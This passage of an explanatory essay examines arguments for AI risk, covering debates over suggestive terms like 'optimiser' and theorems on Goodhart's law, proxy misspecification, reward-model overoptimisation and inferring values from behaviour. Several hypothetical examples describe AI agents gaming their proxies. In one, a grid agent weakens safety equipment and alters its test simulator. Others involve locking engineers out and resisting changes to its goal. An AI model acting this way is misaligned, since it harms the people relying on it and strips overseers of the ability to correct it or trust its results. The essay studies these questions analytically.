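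Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Turner in a comment that many terms are suggestive but denied that the better arguments for risk depend on them. He also thought many particular arguments for accident risk were poor, but blamed generally sloppy reasoning or bad predictions.

Turner still held that a substantial part of the case depended on word games. A revised version of the post on his website, *danger of suggestive terminology*, omits this claim but keeps the complaint about vocabulary and the footnote about people who fear goal-directed optimisers.

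Another commenter worried that Turner was criticising words instead of mistakes. The commenter uses "expectation" to mean an average weighted by probability, and doesn't want to explain each time that no inner consciousness is expecting anything. They proposed that if a bad word has led someone to a bad conclusion, a critic should be able to show the mistake by rewriting the argument in better words. Until the critic has done so, the commenter argued, they should assume that the speaker is not confused.

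Turner replied that he had not been judging people by their vocabulary alone. He said he had repeatedly heard someone use words he thought were bad, talked with them, and found "reasoning mistakes mirroring the badness in their words". He also estimated that he had probably wasted about 3,000 hours of his life because of these word games.

This is better evidence than a list of suspicious terms, because it concerns how people reason. But it is one person's account of his conversations, and the reply doesn't describe any of them in enough detail to check. Careless thinking may also be the cause of careless wording, in which case changing the words would do little to improve the thinking. Another researcher in the thread had seen the same confusions mainly among newcomers, and much less among senior researchers and people with a lot of experience with real AI models.

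Another commenter accepted that only a handful of people understand the arguments well enough to avoid being misled by names, but argued that this did not mean the field had failed, since its success depends much more on its best work than on its average work. Similarly, whether the fear is reasonable depends much more on the best argument for it than on the average one. A good argument is still good even if nine out of ten people who accept its conclusion do so because they confuse two meanings of a word.

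### A machine that makes left shoes

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, doubted that definitions were the right way to tell sense from nonsense. He argued that most people who try to define "optimization pressure" will give a definition that doesn't match how they use the phrase, even if they use it consistently, so their definition may be wrong even when the idea behind it is right. He thought Turner's advice to use longer phrases had the same weakness, since a longer phrase is in effect a definition.

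He suggested asking for a typical example and going through the argument with it. Suppose someone says that "unbounded optimization wants to take over the world" and, when asked for an example, describes a powerful AI system whose goal is to make as many left shoes as possible. The system could presumably make more shoes by using any resources in the universe that it isn't already using for them, so it will try to get those resources.

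You can now say exactly where you disagree. The argument assumes that taking the resources changes nothing else that matters. If the owners of a steelworks would respond by switching the machine off, taking over the steelworks might mean fewer shoes. You can also ask why any AI system would want something in this sense, and ask for an example of one that might want as many left shoes as possible. Wentworth argues that both people will understand these objections, whereas an argument full of very long phrases is hard to follow.

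The shoe machine example answers the complaint about vagueness by showing that the original sentence can have a clear meaning. It is not evidence that anyone will build such a machine. It also keeps the loaded word "wants", although it makes the word easier to notice. The researcher who had seen confusion mainly among newcomers liked concrete examples but had not found that telling people to use them worked very well. Listeners may mistake an accidental feature of an example for part of the general claim, and many supposedly concrete examples bring in even more suggestive terms.

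### Taking the words out

McDermott's method removes the words altogether by replacing suspicious names with codes. Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* quotes another of his examples, a program that records happiness as a STATE-OF-MIND and so may seem to know something about happiness. That looks much more doubtful if you rename STATE-OF-MIND as G1073. Yudkowsky then replaces all the names, after which nobody could tell whether the program was about happiness, apples or hamburgers.

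The test turns the claim that strong optimisation breaks weak safety assumptions into something like "a lot of G1073 breaks weak safety assumptions", which would frighten nobody. But "arsenic is poisonous" is true, and it would look just as empty if a code replaced "arsenic". The difference is that a chemist who knew enough other facts about the coded substance could work out that it was arsenic. A fair test of the claim about optimisation therefore has to replace "optimisation" with a description of what happens.

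A code can also carry its own associations. The person arguing with Dai relabelled "goal-directed optimizer" thinking as "worldview-421 speculation". The new label no longer implies that the theory must be right, but "speculation" suggests that it is probably wrong.

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes a related method for finding out whether people disagree only about words. You forbid the disputed word and see whether they can still state a disagreement. In an old puzzle, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, keeping the trunk between them. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. If you forbid "go round", they have nothing left to argue about, because they agree about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment.

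Dai and his opponent could state their disagreement without the word "optimiser", because they disagree about how future AI systems will work. The opponent accepted that people will eventually have AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, but did not believe that these systems would have the particular internal structure that older theories of AI risk describe.

Plain description can also make a danger easier to see. One commenter on *Dreams of AI alignment* wished people would avoid the word "optimize" because it hides several questions, including what feedback loop changes the quantity, what its steps are, when it operates, whether it has the same effect each time, and what else it does. On the helpline, each round of dismissals probably shortens the average call by less than the one before, because the remaining operators become more alike. Callers with difficult problems also get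 cut off. Those callers are the reason to object, and "the managers optimised call length" doesn't mention them.

The three-step argument in the same thread runs from people's ignorance of human values to badly chosen goals and broken safety assumptions. Without "optimiser", "goal", "wants", "pressure" or close synonyms, it might go like this:

1. Nobody can write a formula that ranks outcomes as people would rank them, and nobody has an agreed method for finding one.
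2. Developers use imperfect formulas and examples to adjust networks anyway. Some of the resulting networks act in ways that make certain outcomes much more common, in many different situations, and people would hate some of these outcomes.
3. The more a network can change what happens, the more often it creates situations in which its developers' precautions no longer work.

This version depends on at least six factual premises. The last is unstated in the original argument, but without it, a disaster does not follow from a failed precaution.

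| Premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The formulas and examples that developers use rank some important outcomes wrongly | A formula whose highest-ranked outcomes people still approve of after careful thought |
| A trained network's actions consistently favour certain outcomes, even in unfamiliar situations | Networks whose behaviour breaks up into unrelated habits when circumstances change |
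| People would hate some of the outcomes it favours | Networks that reliably favour acceptable outcomes despite errors in the formula |
| The harm grows as the network becomes better at changing what happens | More capable networks that do less damage under the same faulty formula |
| The network's actions can make the developers' precautions fail | Precautions that hold whatever the network does |
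| People will not notice and repair the damage in time | Failures that people keep catching early and reversing, even with very capable networks |

None of these premises is true by definition, and none requires a machine with a will of its own. Someone could believe all six without having heard of optimisers, so the argument doesn't depend on how that word is defined. But the three original steps made it easy to overlook how much they assumed. A reader who pictures a "powerful optimiser" already has in mind something that favours the same outcomes everywhere, and may not notice that this is a prediction about trained networks.

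A critic could object that "consistently favour certain outcomes" is just another way of saying "goal-directed". Chalmers recommends repeating the procedure when this happens. You could replace the phrase with a description of an experiment, such as blocking a network's usual route to a result and recording whether it finds another. "Outcomes that people would hate" is harder to replace, because it involves a judgement of good and bad. Chalmers allows for this kind of difficulty, noting that if a language had only one moral word, forbidding it might leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. He thinks such cases are rare.

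Long phrases can also sound more exact than they are. One commenter warned that Turner's replacements make it seem that we know what we are talking about when we don't. Turner had suggested replacing "optimal" with a phrase about expected utility and the beliefs we attribute to someone, but it is unclear what a belief is or how to attribute one reliably. It is also unclear which people are meant in "as people would rank them", or how long they have had to think.

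Neutral words can make a system sound harmless, too. The title of Zack M. Davis's post *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* refers to deep neural networks, and the post describes training them as fitting curves. This is accurate, but it is not enough to predict how a network will respond to an input unlike any it was trained on. In the discussion of *deep learning is function approximation*, one participant argued that the mathematical theory of learning is not enough either, without further assumptions about which functions training favours. If a network one day produced a series of actions that killed everyone, the theory would not have ruled it out, and we could only say afterwards that seeking power had turned out to be the simpler function.

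## Why would a slightly wrong goal do more harm when pursued more strongly?

The case for concern assumes that a faulty goal does more harm as the system pursuing it gets better at changing what happens. This isn't obvious, because a goal that is nearly right should usually lead in nearly the right direction. Researchers have proved several theorems about when it doesn't. The theorems rest on very different assumptions, and some of the results are much more worrying than others.

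### Two trains at a junction

Cross and colleagues, whose definition of an optimiser includes a number *k* for optimising power, give a small example. Two trains approach a railway junction, and an AI agent controls a switch in front of each. People want both trains to go straight on. A train that turns loses time, and if both turn, they crash. The agent scores three of the four outcomes exactly as people do, but gives the crash the highest score.

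| Outcome | Value to people | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the crash starts with a probability of 1% and the other outcomes with 33% each. The next table shows how the Boltzmann optimiser shifts probability towards high scores as *k* rises.

| *k* | Both go straight | Crash | Agent's average score | Average value to people |
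|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 1% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 82% | 7% | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 80% | 18% | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 18% | 82% | 0.98 | 0.16 |

The agent's average score keeps rising. The value to people peaks at about 0.82 when *k* is near 9, and then falls towards zero.

This happens because the optimiser shifts probability fastest between outcomes whose scores are far apart. Going straight scores 0.2 and 0.5 higher than the two slow outcomes, so they soon become rare, and people benefit. The crash scores only 0.1 higher than going straight, so the odds of a crash relative to going straight double only when *k* rises by about 7. Those odds start at 1 to 33 and are even at about *k* = 35. By then, the optimiser has almost no way to raise the score further except by replacing safe journeys with crashes.

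Making the crash rarer at the start only delays this. If its starting probability were one in a million, and the other three outcomes shared the rest equally, the odds would be even at about *k* = 127.

But the result also depends on the crash having the highest score, because the highest-scoring outcome dominates under very strong optimisation. If the agent had scored the crash at 0.85, that would still be a huge mistake, but going straight would have the highest score, so the value to people would approach 0.9 as *k* grew.

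### How few mistakes are few enough?

The agent at the junction is wrong about a quarter of the outcomes, which is more than slightly wrong. But a railway with 20 switches has over a million possible settings, so a single mistake there would be a tiny share of the total.

Cross and colleagues imagine researchers who can test an agent before releasing it and guarantee that it scores all but a certain share of outcomes as people do. They call a goal *catastrophic* if pursuing it drives the average value to people to the lowest possible level as *k* grows without limit, whatever the starting probabilities and whichever optimiser pursues it. They prove that if people consider no outcome perfect and don't value all outcomes equally, some catastrophic goal will pass any test that allows even one mistake. To construct such a goal, they copy people's values but give the worst outcome a perfect score,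 as in the junction example.

If people consider some outcomes perfect, the test can be less strict. A catastrophic goal must then also mark down every perfect outcome, or an optimiser might settle on one of them. If 100 of 1,000 outcomes are perfect and people's values have at least three levels, a catastrophic goal must contain at least 101 mistakes. Goals with fewer mistakes may still lead to bad results with some optimisers.

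Cross and colleagues proved a bleaker theorem for continuous worlds, where a state is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of atoms in a box, and similar states have similar values. Researchers test the agent by checking that its scores rarely differ from people's by more than some tolerance. However small they make the tolerance and the permitted rate of failure, a catastrophic goal can still pass. It follows people's values almost everywhere but has a thin spike at the state they like least. The test will hardly ever detect a thin enough spike, but a strong enough optimiser will end up there.

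These theorems show that catastrophic goals exist, but not how often training produces them. Cross and colleagues accept this and add that the goal with the spike is "not particularly natural". To say how likely such a goal is, you would need the probability of each goal that training might produce. They suggest assuming that training favours simple goals, but how simple a goal is depends on the language you use to describe it, and a suitable choice of language can make almost any particular goal likely or unlikely.

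The theorems still show that agreement with people on nearly all outcomes isn't enough to rule out disaster. The spike also needn't be at the worst state to do harm. If training left a high enough spike at a random state, a strong optimiser would take the world there, and the damage would depend on how bad a typical state is.

The mistake in the goal can also be fairly small. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent with one valuable final goal and an *instrumental goal*, which is worth reaching only because it helps with other goals, as money does. The proxy reward matches the true reward, except that it also gives the agent a twentieth of the final goal's reward for being at the instrumental goal. Suppose the final goal gives 1,000 points but the agent can reach it only once in 100 steps, an average of 10 points a step. Staying at the instrumental goal gives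 50 points a step, so an agent that maximises its average reward stays there for ever. This is one constructed example, and it works because the final reward is large but rare. But designers could easily make the mistake of giving some reward for useful intermediate steps.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The junction is an example of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975, in a discussion of monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

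*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because a proxy is imperfectly correlated with the true objective. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidates will usually be worse than their height suggests. Similarly, the helpline operator with the shortest calls this month was probably lucky with callers as well as skilful. The top scorer may still be the best choice, even if they turn out worse than their score suggested. Regressional Goodhart is the easiest form to deal with, because you can use Bayes' rule to allow for the luck.

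In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes the proxy beyond the range where it correlated with the goal. An operator whose calls last four minutes may well be better than one whose calls last eight, but an operator whose calls last ten seconds is hanging up on people. This failure is harder to anticipate, because the relationship may change suddenly and ordinary data show few signs of this in advance.

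*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy is correlated with the true objective but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a system that scores answers may learn to reward length. Selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when someone deliberately games the proxy, like the operator who pretends that the line has failed. The models studied in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* were too weak for such strategies, so the paper treated them as a possibility for later systems and warned against extrapolating its results to stronger models.

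Manheim and Garrabrant argue that these problems matter more when more power goes into optimising the proxy. But you can't predict from the four forms alone whether the true objective will rise more slowly, level off or fall. You also need a model of how the error behaves.

### Where do the very highest scores come from?

Suppose each candidate, such as a job applicant, a plan or a version of a neural network, has a proxy score equal to its true value plus an error. You optimise by discarding candidates below a cutoff score and then raising the cutoff. As the cutoff rises, the average true value of the remaining candidates depends on whether the highest scores come from high true values or from large errors.

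That depends on the *tails* of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. Height has a light tail, and nobody is three times as tall as the average adult. Wealth has a heavy tail, and some people are thousands of times richer than average. If two strangers are 4.2 metres tall between them, they are probably both tall, but if they own a billion dollars between them, one of them probably owns nearly all of it. A tail is formally heavy if the probability of exceeding a value *x* eventually shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of *x*.

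*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about this kind of selection. Both assume that the error is independent of the true value and that the true value has a finite average.

- If the error has a heavy tail and the true value has a sufficiently lighter one, the average true value of the selected candidates eventually returns to what it was before any selection.
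- If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected candidates grows without limit.

"Catastrophic" in their title therefore means that optimising ends up no better than not optimising, not that things get worse than they were at the start.

The normal distribution, or bell curve, has a light tail. If true value and error both follow normal distributions with an average of zero and the same spread, then on average half of any score is true value. A candidate that scores 10 has an expected true value of 5, and one that scores 20 has an expected true value of 10. The proxy overstates the true value of both candidates, but choosing the one with the higher score still gives a higher true value on average.

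*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies several heavy-tailed cases. In one, the true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the error follows a *power law*, a common type of heavy-tailed distribution. As the cutoff rises, the average true value rises at first, then drops sharply back to 0.5, where it began.

A property of power laws helps to explain the drop. When an error that follows a power law is above some level, its average is a fixed multiple of that level. Say the multiple is 1.5 and the cutoff is 10. Candidates with a true value of 0 need an error of at least 10 to pass, so those that pass score 15 on average. Candidates with a true value of 1 need an error of only 9, so those that pass score 1 + 13.5 = 14.5 on average. The worse candidates are less likely to pass, but those that do tend to score higher,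 so raising the cutoff again removes a larger share of the better ones.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this *strong* Goodhart, where further optimisation does harm, as opposed to *weak* Goodhart, where it merely stops helping. They also give a rough guide to how selective you can safely be when errors are heavy-tailed. If the proxy and the true value have a correlation of 0.9, you can't safely be much more selective than choosing the top half. To choose the top 1%, you need a correlation of about 0.99995.

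Even when a proxy's error follows a power law, the proxy becomes an excellent guide to the true value among the highest-scoring candidates if the true value follows a power law with a heavier tail. Even in one case where the error had the heavier tail, optimisation became harmful only when it selected about one candidate in four million.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of a recommendation system shows that maximising a measure can give a poor result even when the measure correlates well with the true goal. The system adjusts what it shows a user according to the user's answers, and the user's stated tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The designers' measure of satisfaction underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. The version that did best on the measure scored 61,099 on it but only 986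 on true satisfaction, while another version scored 56,539 on true satisfaction. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present this as suggestive and don't claim that it shows what happens in practice.

### When errors depend on the true value

Independence is a strong assumption, because the designers of a proxy may make bigger mistakes about some kinds of outcome than others. Without it, the results can be far worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero at every level of true value and always has the same spread, but has heavier tails where the true value is lower. As the cutoff rises, the average true value of the selected candidates falls without limit, because the highest scores increasingly come from very bad candidates with very large errors.

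Light-tailed error doesn't guarantee success either. Kwa and colleagues imagine a proxy that is exact for very good and very bad candidates but has a normally distributed error for middling ones, whose true value is between −1 and 1. If that error has a wide enough spread, nearly all the candidates above a high enough cutoff score are middling. Raising the cutoff further can't lift their true value above 1.

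*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that optimising a proxy harder can help or harm, depending on how true value and error are jointly distributed. If they follow a joint normal distribution and true value varies more than error, stronger optimisation keeps raising the average true value, even when error and true value are related. In this case, called *benign* Goodhart, the correlation between proxy and true value still falls to zero among the top candidates, so losing it isn't a reliable sign of harm. But if large errors go with low true values and the error has a heavy tail, optimisation drives the average true value to its minimum. This happens faster when the tail is somewhat lighter, so knowing how heavy the tails are isn't enough to predict the harm.

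Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two *reward models*, networks that learn from human judgements to score a language model's answers. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 texts written by a language model, and also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors have light tails too, and the search could have missed rare extremes.

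*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that optimising against small reward models eventually made answers worse. If the reward models' errors were both light-tailed and independent of the answers' true value, optimisation should have kept improving the answers. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true value.

Developers can cap the reward so that no error can be enormous, but the cap can create a new error. For example, a stock-trading system's profits have a heavy tail, and under a capped reward the system is penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

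In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers can't know in advance which case they are in. The error is the difference between the proxy and what people really want. Nobody can write down what people want, so nobody can measure the error's tail. They add that a general-purpose system's error can grow in any of the many respects the proxy leaves out, and conclude that strong Goodhart is a "plausible default".

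The first part of this argument is convincing, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because not knowing how heavy a tail is gives no reason to think it heavy. Maier and colleagues also say that avoiding strong Goodhart requires the error to have a thinner tail than the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simplest case is a counterexample. The true value in that case is between 0 and 1, and the error has an exponential tail, which is thicker. Optimisation raises the average true value to a level that is close to the maximum if the errors are small, and the average then stays there.

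### Leaving something out

The tail results treat the error as random. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a more specific error, in which the proxy leaves out some of what people care about. In the paper's model, people want more of each of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot is given a proxy that includes only some of these attributes.

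One of their examples is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Each is given a number, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the numbers can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

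Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1 and diversity and well-being each start at 7, for a total of 16. As the system moves resources towards the two attributes in the proxy, the total rises, reaching 20 when all four are at 5. Further optimisation raises revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each and reduces the other two to zero, so the total falls to about 14.1. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to about 14.1.

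This example follows the same pattern as the junction, except that nobody gave a high score to anything bad. The first exchanges were worthwhile because the service had plenty of diversity and well-being and little of the other two attributes. The system continued after they stopped being worthwhile because its proxy left out diversity and well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If any were higher, the system could use it up to get slightly more of something in the proxy.

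Their main theorem gives conditions under which people can end up arbitrarily badly off. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. Under some technical conditions, the second requirement can be met if each extra unit of an attribute adds less value than the last, or if it uses more resources. In the recommendation service, each extra unit of revenue is worth the same but takes up more of users' attention than the last. If the value of an extra unit and the resources it uses both stayed constant for every attribute, the theorem wouldn't apply.

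Under these conditions, the theorem covers every fixed proxy that rises with the attributes it mentions and leaves out at least one other, however cleverly the designers choose which to include. This makes it more worrying than the theorems about spikes, which only show that some bad proxy exists. However, the theorem applies only if the robot pursues the proxy as far as it can and the attributes trade off against each other.

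The result also assumes that the designers never change the proxy, which is unlike most engineering. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that people can keep gaining if they regularly replace the proxy with one based on the attributes that matter most at the time. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly relative to how fast people respond, and only until the most important attributes become equally important. The robot also must not waste resources. If it might destroy much of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately. Finally, people must still be able to change the proxy, which a robot pursuing the old one might have reason to prevent.

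### Getting the trade-offs wrong

Cross and colleagues report that Neth, reviewing this result in 2026, found it insightful but too narrow in the proxies it covered. Neth argued that proxies that include everything people care about, but are simpler than their actual values, deserve as much study.

Cross and colleagues therefore considered agents that care about all the right attributes and prefer more of each, but may weigh them differently than people do. Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. It cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and has accurate figures for both. If it buys better ingredients, it can't serve as many meals.

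Such an agent will end up on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states where you can't improve one attribute without making another worse. This rules out waste, but the frontier may include states that people dislike, such as serving as many meals as possible with no regard for whether anyone enjoys them. Cross and colleagues proved that if the set of possible states is limited in size, then for any state on the frontier, there is a goal that gives weight to every attribute and leads to that state. The worst outcome such a goal can lead to is therefore the frontier state that people value least.

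This theorem, too, is only about which goals exist. How much people lose from a given mistake about their values also depends on the choices available. Suppose people value two attributes, *a* and *b*, according to 2*a* + *b*, while the agent pursues *a* + 2*b*. If the only limit is that *a* and *b* (neither negative) add up to at most 1, the agent puts everything into *b*, and people get 1, half of the best possible result. If instead the squares of *a* and *b* add up to at most 1, the agent chooses some of each, and people get about 80% of the best possible result.

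A full catastrophe, where people end up with the worst possible state, requires a stranger set of options. One state beats another if it is better on some attributes and at least as good on the rest. For a full catastrophe, there must be a possible state that neither beats any other nor is beaten by one. Cross and colleagues call this possible but "not terribly natural". At the restaurant, serving the maximum number of unpleasant meals still beats serving fewer equally unpleasant meals, so it isn't the worst state. Knowing every attribute that matters therefore removes some of the danger, but an agent can still sacrifice one of them almost completely.

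### How much would you have to specify?

Designers usually fix a failure once they know about it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that no single bad outcome is inevitable, but argue that there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance. They imagine an AI agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards it for few outages and for passing tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because safety equipment shuts part of the grid down, so the agent makes the equipment less sensitive, and then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. The designers could forbid both tricks, but the agent might find others.

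Their main theorem gives a minimum for the amount of information about people's values that a safe goal must contain. They measure this in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. (These are bits of information, not Yudkowsky's bits of optimisation.) Three quantities determine the minimum:

- The *safety threshold* T is the average value, on a scale with a maximum of 1, below which they call the result catastrophic.
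- The *baseline* B describes what happens when a very capable agent pursues a goal that has nothing to do with what people want. It is the average value of the result plus half its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies.
- The *attainability* A is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might find itself in. The theorem uses the figure for the most attainable outcome.

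The goal must then contain at least this many bits:

bits ≥ (1 ÷ A) × [T × log₂(T ÷ B) + (1 − T) × log₂((1 − T) ÷ (1 − B))]

The part in square brackets is roughly the information needed to pick out a safe outcome. It is divided by A because the designers don't know which outcomes will be attainable. If each outcome has only a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, they need something like a list of a million safe outcomes, which the agent can go through until it finds one it can bring about.

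With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the square bracket comes to about 2.33 bits. An attainability of one in a million raises the minimum to about 2.3 million bits. Changing the inputs gives very different results:

| Threshold | Baseline | Attainability | Minimum bits | As a computer file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | One in a million | 2.3 million | 290 kilobytes |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | One in a million | 4.0 million | 500 kilobytes |
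| 0.9 | 0.01 | One in a million | 5.5 million | 690 kilobytes |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | One in a billion | 2.3 billion | 290 megabytes |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | One in 10¹⁵ | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 290 terabytes |

The first of these is about as much information as the plain text of a short novel, which is no obstacle for developers who train systems on huge amounts of data. This amount is only a minimum, so a goal with that much information could still be unsafe. But with these inputs, the theorem doesn't show that specifying a safe goal is impractical.

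Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for an agent that writes code. They think specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. The list could well be that long, because they define an outcome as a complete record of everything the agent will observe, and no agent could reliably produce one exact record. But the terabytes would have to come from the term in square brackets, which grows very slowly as the baseline shrinks. With a threshold of 0.5, that term would reach one terabyte only if the baseline were about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion. Pursuing an unrelated goal would then have to be almost unimaginably unlikely to produce anything of value.

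The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its environment and optimises a fixed goal completely. Marklund and colleagues say that a designer who kept updating the goal should be able to do better.

The theorem's most questionable assumption is that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one tells you nothing about any other. People who learned that a blackout on Monday was bad would have no idea whether a blackout on Tuesday was bad too. If values were like that, the only way to specify them would be to go through the outcomes one by one, so it isn't surprising that the theorem requires so much information. But the electricity company could rule out a huge number of outcomes by saying that it doesn't want blackouts.

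Marklund and colleagues recognise this problem and prove a second version of the theorem, in which outcomes fall into known categories. All outcomes in a category have the same value, but the values of different categories are still independent. The formula stays the same, except that A is now the attainability of a category, meaning the probability that a capable agent could bring about at least one outcome in it. They argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. In the extreme case where either everything in a category is attainable or nothing is, a category is no easier to reach than a single outcome in it.

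That extreme case seems unlikely for broad categories. An agent that can't produce one exact sequence of events in which the lights stay on may still have many other ways to keep them on. If it could bring about an outcome in the most attainable category half the time, the minimum in the first row of the table would fall from 2.3 million bits to about 5. The minimum therefore depends mostly on whether people's values fall into such broad categories, or whether a category that sounds safe, such as "the lights stay on", also contains outcomes that people would hate.

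## How well do human values need to be understood?

If an electricity company tells an AI agent to keep the lights on, the agent could obey by locking the engineers out of the control room, because the instruction doesn't forbid it. Somebody who understood human values completely could exclude every such outcome, but according to the case for concern, nobody understands them that well. That claim might mean that people can't write their values down, that nobody can work them out from behaviour, that people disagree about them, or that an AI system wouldn't know them. Each of these needs its own evidence, and language models have made the last one much harder to believe.

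### Writing values down

Matthew Barnett's post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) quotes an old example of Yudkowsky's. Your mother is stuck in a burning building, and you wish for her to be further from its centre. A genie grants the wish by throwing her out, although you wanted her to live. If you add that she must survive, the genie may bring her out with terrible burns, so you have to mention her health too. Yudkowsky accepted that a finite description would cover every judgement you would make, but thought it would be very long.

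Many things simpler than human values are also hard to write down. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, made this point in a research agenda that Barnett quotes. Programming a rule that identifies cats in pictures is implausibly difficult, but a system can learn to identify them from examples. A system may also be able to learn values, if there is something suitable to learn them from.

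### Reading values off behaviour

One way to learn what people value is *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program observes someone's choices and infers the reward that would explain them. These programs usually assume that people choose well apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, so the program has to work out both what someone wants and how they go wrong in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine both.

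They use the word *planner* for whatever turns a person's wants into choices. If R is the reward and p is the planner, then p(R) is the person's *policy*, meaning what they would do in every situation. The observer sees only the policy. Suppose that Anna always takes cake when someone offers her cake or fruit. At least four explanations fit:

| Anna's planner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | What would be good for Anna |
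|---|---|---|---|
| Picks whatever has the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Picks whatever has the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Fruit |
| Picks cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Makes no difference |
| Prefers fruit but gives in to temptation | 0 | 1 | Fruit |

Watching Anna for longer won't help, because all four explanations predict the same choices. Every possible reward fits her behaviour, since some planner would produce that behaviour from it. This makes it risky to act on her behalf. Whatever policy a helper follows, there is a reward that fits the evidence under which the policy falls short of the best result by at least half the worst possible shortfall.

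Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation in cases like this. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and found that this measure favours the wrong explanations. Given a full description of what Anna does, the explanations in the first three rows of the table need only a little extra code. The fourth needs details of how temptation affects her. Describing real biases takes many such details. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

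For any sensible explanation of a person's behaviour, there is another of about the same complexity in which the person wants the exact opposite but pursues it so badly that they behave the same way. This assumes a reasonable choice of programming language for measuring complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than silly ones, but they call this a conjecture.

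Their solution is to add assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake, which they call *normative assumptions*. People must already share some of these, because they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. The theorem rules out learning values from behaviour without any assumptions, but nobody learns them that way. Talking is behaviour too, and an observer who made no assumptions couldn't rule out that Anna always says the opposite of what she means. But it is reasonable to assume that people usually mean what they say. A language model may pick up many more of these assumptions from the huge amount of writing it is trained on, in which people explain and criticise one another's choices.

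### A future with everything but boredom

Whatever a system learns in this way will probably be slightly wrong. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that this could be fatal. A mind with almost all human values but no dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of making a discovery but not care whether there was anything to discover. A third might make real discoveries without being conscious, so nobody would enjoy them.

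Yudkowsky thought that several omissions would be this bad, though not every one. He compared a goal that is 90% right to a telephone number with one wrong digit, which doesn't connect you to somebody 90% similar to the person you wanted. He also argued that a mind, however clever, would have no reason to reject endless repetition as pointless unless it already valued variety.

A critic replied that long-lived animals in changing surroundings tend to get bored, and that competition between AI systems would preserve boredom because the systems would have to keep learning. But a system can explore because exploring is useful and stop when it has nothing left to gain, so the critic's argument depends on the competition never ending.

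Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, thinks Yudkowsky's examples show that you can't safely remove a whole component of human values, and that this implies little about smaller errors. She could not think of a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. For example, an AI system might value satisfaction a little more relative to joy than it should, but it is hard to see why that would ruin the future.

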